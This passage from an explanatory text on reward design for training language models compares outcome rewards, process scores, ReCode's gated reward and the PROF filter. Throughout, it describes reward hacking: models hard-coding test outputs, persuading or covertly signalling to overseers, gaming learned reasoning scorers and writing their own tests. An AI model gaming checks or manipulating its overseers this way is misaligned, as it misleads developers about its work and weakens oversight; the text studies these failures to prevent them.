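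MONA does not prevent exploits within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The model could also gain approval by persuading the overseer that a bad step is useful. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, which turns some multi-step exploits into single-step ones.

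Automating the overseer can undo the protection. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model completed each episode, and its result served as the approval. The model in training again conveyed nationality through tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. Progress rewards carry the same risk, because if the prover can exploit a faulty answer check, the steps that make the exploit possible earn credit.

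### Paying for readable reasoning

Sometimes a developer wants a quality that the answer check doesn't measure and will accept lower accuracy to get it. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for language consistency to the reward for correct answers, because an earlier model had mixed languages in its reasoning. The added reward was the proportion of words in the reasoning written in the target language. It slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

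This additive reward differs between correct responses, so it changes the optimum by design. A policy-invariant version would have left two correct responses tied even if only one of them kept to a single language. Whether a response keeps to a single language is also easy to compute, so this reward is harder to exploit than a learned judgement of whether reasoning is good.

### Process scores that depend on the answer

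A developer who does want a learned judgement can limit the damage from its errors by using it only for correct answers. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, apply this to programming with a method they first called Posterior-GRPO. A response earns

1 for the required format + v(1 + σ),

where v is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, and σ is a learned score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning that precedes the program. In the required format, a wrong response earns 1 and a correct one earns between 2 and 3.

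This gate resembles the bonus for good reasoning in Zhang, Li and colleagues' method, but σ has much more influence here. Suppose that in the hard-problem example, guesses have an average σ of 0.1 and derivations 0.8. Leaving out the format reward, guessing earns 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66 and derivation earns 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so derivation becomes the better policy. With their weaker bonus, guessing would still earn more, at 0.49 compared with 0.38.

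The stronger bonus can also reduce accuracy more, here from 60 to 40 per cent. Because a correct answer receives between 1 and 2 before the format reward, the best policy under this reward may be only half as accurate as the most accurate policy available. Under the weaker bonus, it must be at least 80 per cent as accurate. The same ratios limit how far each bonus can correct the outcome reward. Fan and colleagues' gate can favour derivation over guessing only if derivation succeeds more than half as often, while the weaker bonus requires it to succeed more than 80 per cent as often. Strengthening the correction therefore weakens the guarantee on accuracy.

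Fan and colleagues had a language model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved and damaged versions of it. They trained the scorer to rank the better version in each pair higher. On 219 pairs from a new benchmark, the scorer picked the better reasoning 62.6 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7 per cent, so the pairs were hard to judge.

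Even with this weak scorer, the gated reward raised average accuracy on programming benchmarks to 58.5 per cent, compared with 54.9 for outcome-only GRPO and 50.4 before training. On three mathematics benchmarks, a model trained with the same scorer averaged 51.5 per cent, compared with 48.0 for GRPO. Both models scored 83.0 on the largest benchmark, so the difference came from the two smaller ones.

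When Fan and colleagues removed the gate and added σ to the reward for every response, right or wrong, σ rose to nearly 1 within 50 updates and accuracy on new problems stalled. Multiplying σ by the share of tests passed, which gave partly working programs some of it, also did worse than the strict gate.

Even with the gate, a model that writes correct programs can still raise its reward by making its reasoning appealing to the scorer. When every program in a group is correct, σ alone determines the update, and dividing by the standard deviation can again amplify small, unreliable differences. The gate also gives no credit to a response with sound reasoning and a trivial coding error, such as a missing import.

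#### Choosing which responses to train on

Ye and colleagues use the PRM's scores only to choose which responses to train on. Their method, PROF (process consistency filter), samples more responses than it needs. Among correct responses, it keeps those with the highest average step score. Among wrong ones, it either chooses at random or keeps those with the lowest scores. It aims for equal numbers of correct and wrong responses, and GRPO then trains on them using only their outcome rewards.

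The filter still changes what the model learns, because discarding a response has the same effect as setting its advantage to zero. If D and G are both correct and PROF keeps only D, the update makes D more likely and gives G no credit. But a PRM error can't make the update reward a wrong answer. At worst, PROF discards a wrong response because its PRM score is high, and the update doesn't penalize it.

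Ye and colleagues compared PROF with GRPO and with a reward that adds the average step score to the outcome reward. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over five mathematics benchmarks, with each method at its best setting.

| Model | Outcome-only GRPO | Step score added | PROF, correct responses only | PROF, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
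| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Adding the step score lowered accuracy for all three models and made responses long and repetitive. Using the same kind of information as a filter mostly helped. Filtering only the correct responses was safer, since filtering both correct and incorrect responses did worse than GRPO on the Llama model. The 7-billion-parameter model still reached 51.0 per cent when the filter on correct responses used a smaller and weaker PRM from Skywork.

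PROF needs extra computation for the additional responses and the PRM. Ye and colleagues report that it still scored almost 2 points higher than GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model when they matched the estimated computation.

The effect on reasoning was smaller than it appears from the headline figures. A Claude model found flaws in 26.3 per cent of the correct responses from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Discarding the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.9 per cent of the flawed responses, compared with the roughly 50 per cent that discarding half at random would have removed. About 18 per cent of the remaining responses still had flaws.

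A Claude model found flaws in 8 per cent of the trained GRPO model's correct test responses and 6 per cent of the trained PROF model's. Ye and colleagues measured the untrained and trained models on separate sets of responses, so the fall from 26.3 per cent before training to 8 per cent after GRPO is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that outcome-only training removed most of the flawed reasoning. This is consistent with the two-response example, which concerns a single prompt. Across many problems, a sound method usually succeeds more often than a flawed one, so outcome rewards favour it.

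PROF also filters least on hard problems, where guessing is probably most common. Suppose it samples 16 responses and keeps 8. If only three are correct, it keeps all three, however low their step scores. It starts to discard correct responses only when there are more than four. On a hard problem where the few correct answers are guesses, PROF therefore reinforces the guesses just as GRPO would. The largest gains Ye and colleagues report are on the hardest test problems, probably because the model carried over better habits from easier training problems.

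### Weighing one error against the other

Any reward for visible reasoning can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the scorer, and the loan task shows that a decision can depend on something the reasoning doesn't openly state. Replacing a faulty outcome reward with a process score therefore introduces a different source of error. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise. When both rewards are imperfect, a developer has to estimate which will have the larger error once the model has trained against it.

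On expert-labelled solutions, the panel that Ren and colleagues used to detect shortcuts wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean ones and missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts. Suppose a developer used such a panel to cancel the reward for any correct answer it flagged. In the example of hard problems, derivation would earn 0.4 × 0.83 = 0.33 and guessing 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.23. Despite the panel's errors, derivation would be the better policy whenever it succeeded at least 47 per cent as often as guessing.

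Those error rates come from models that had not trained against the panel. During training, the model would earn more reward by finding shortcuts that the panel misses. If 55 per cent of its shortcuts passed, derivation would have almost no advantage over guessing, and above roughly that rate guessing would again be the better policy. If more than 83 per cent passed, the panel would be worse than no panel, because it would cancel the reward for derivations more often than for guesses.

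A checker that looks only for incorrect steps would make different errors. Ren and colleagues tried one on correct answers that their own auditor had sorted into shortcuts and honest solutions. It passed only 14.7 per cent of the shortcuts, but it also flagged 53.0 per cent of the honest solutions for local slips. Used as a gate, it would strongly discourage guessing but also withhold the reward from more than half of the honest solutions.

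A developer can estimate the outcome reward's error by asking experts to read a sample of correct answers from a model trained on outcomes alone. To estimate the step score's error, the experts need answers from late in training against that score, because early answers won't contain the exploits the model has learned. In mathematics, the 8 per cent of flawed solutions that remained after outcome-only training leaves a step score little to correct, so even modest exploitation could outweigh the benefit. The case for changing the optimum is stronger when the model can influence how its success is measured, as it did by writing its own tests, because more training on the outcome reward then makes that reward less accurate.
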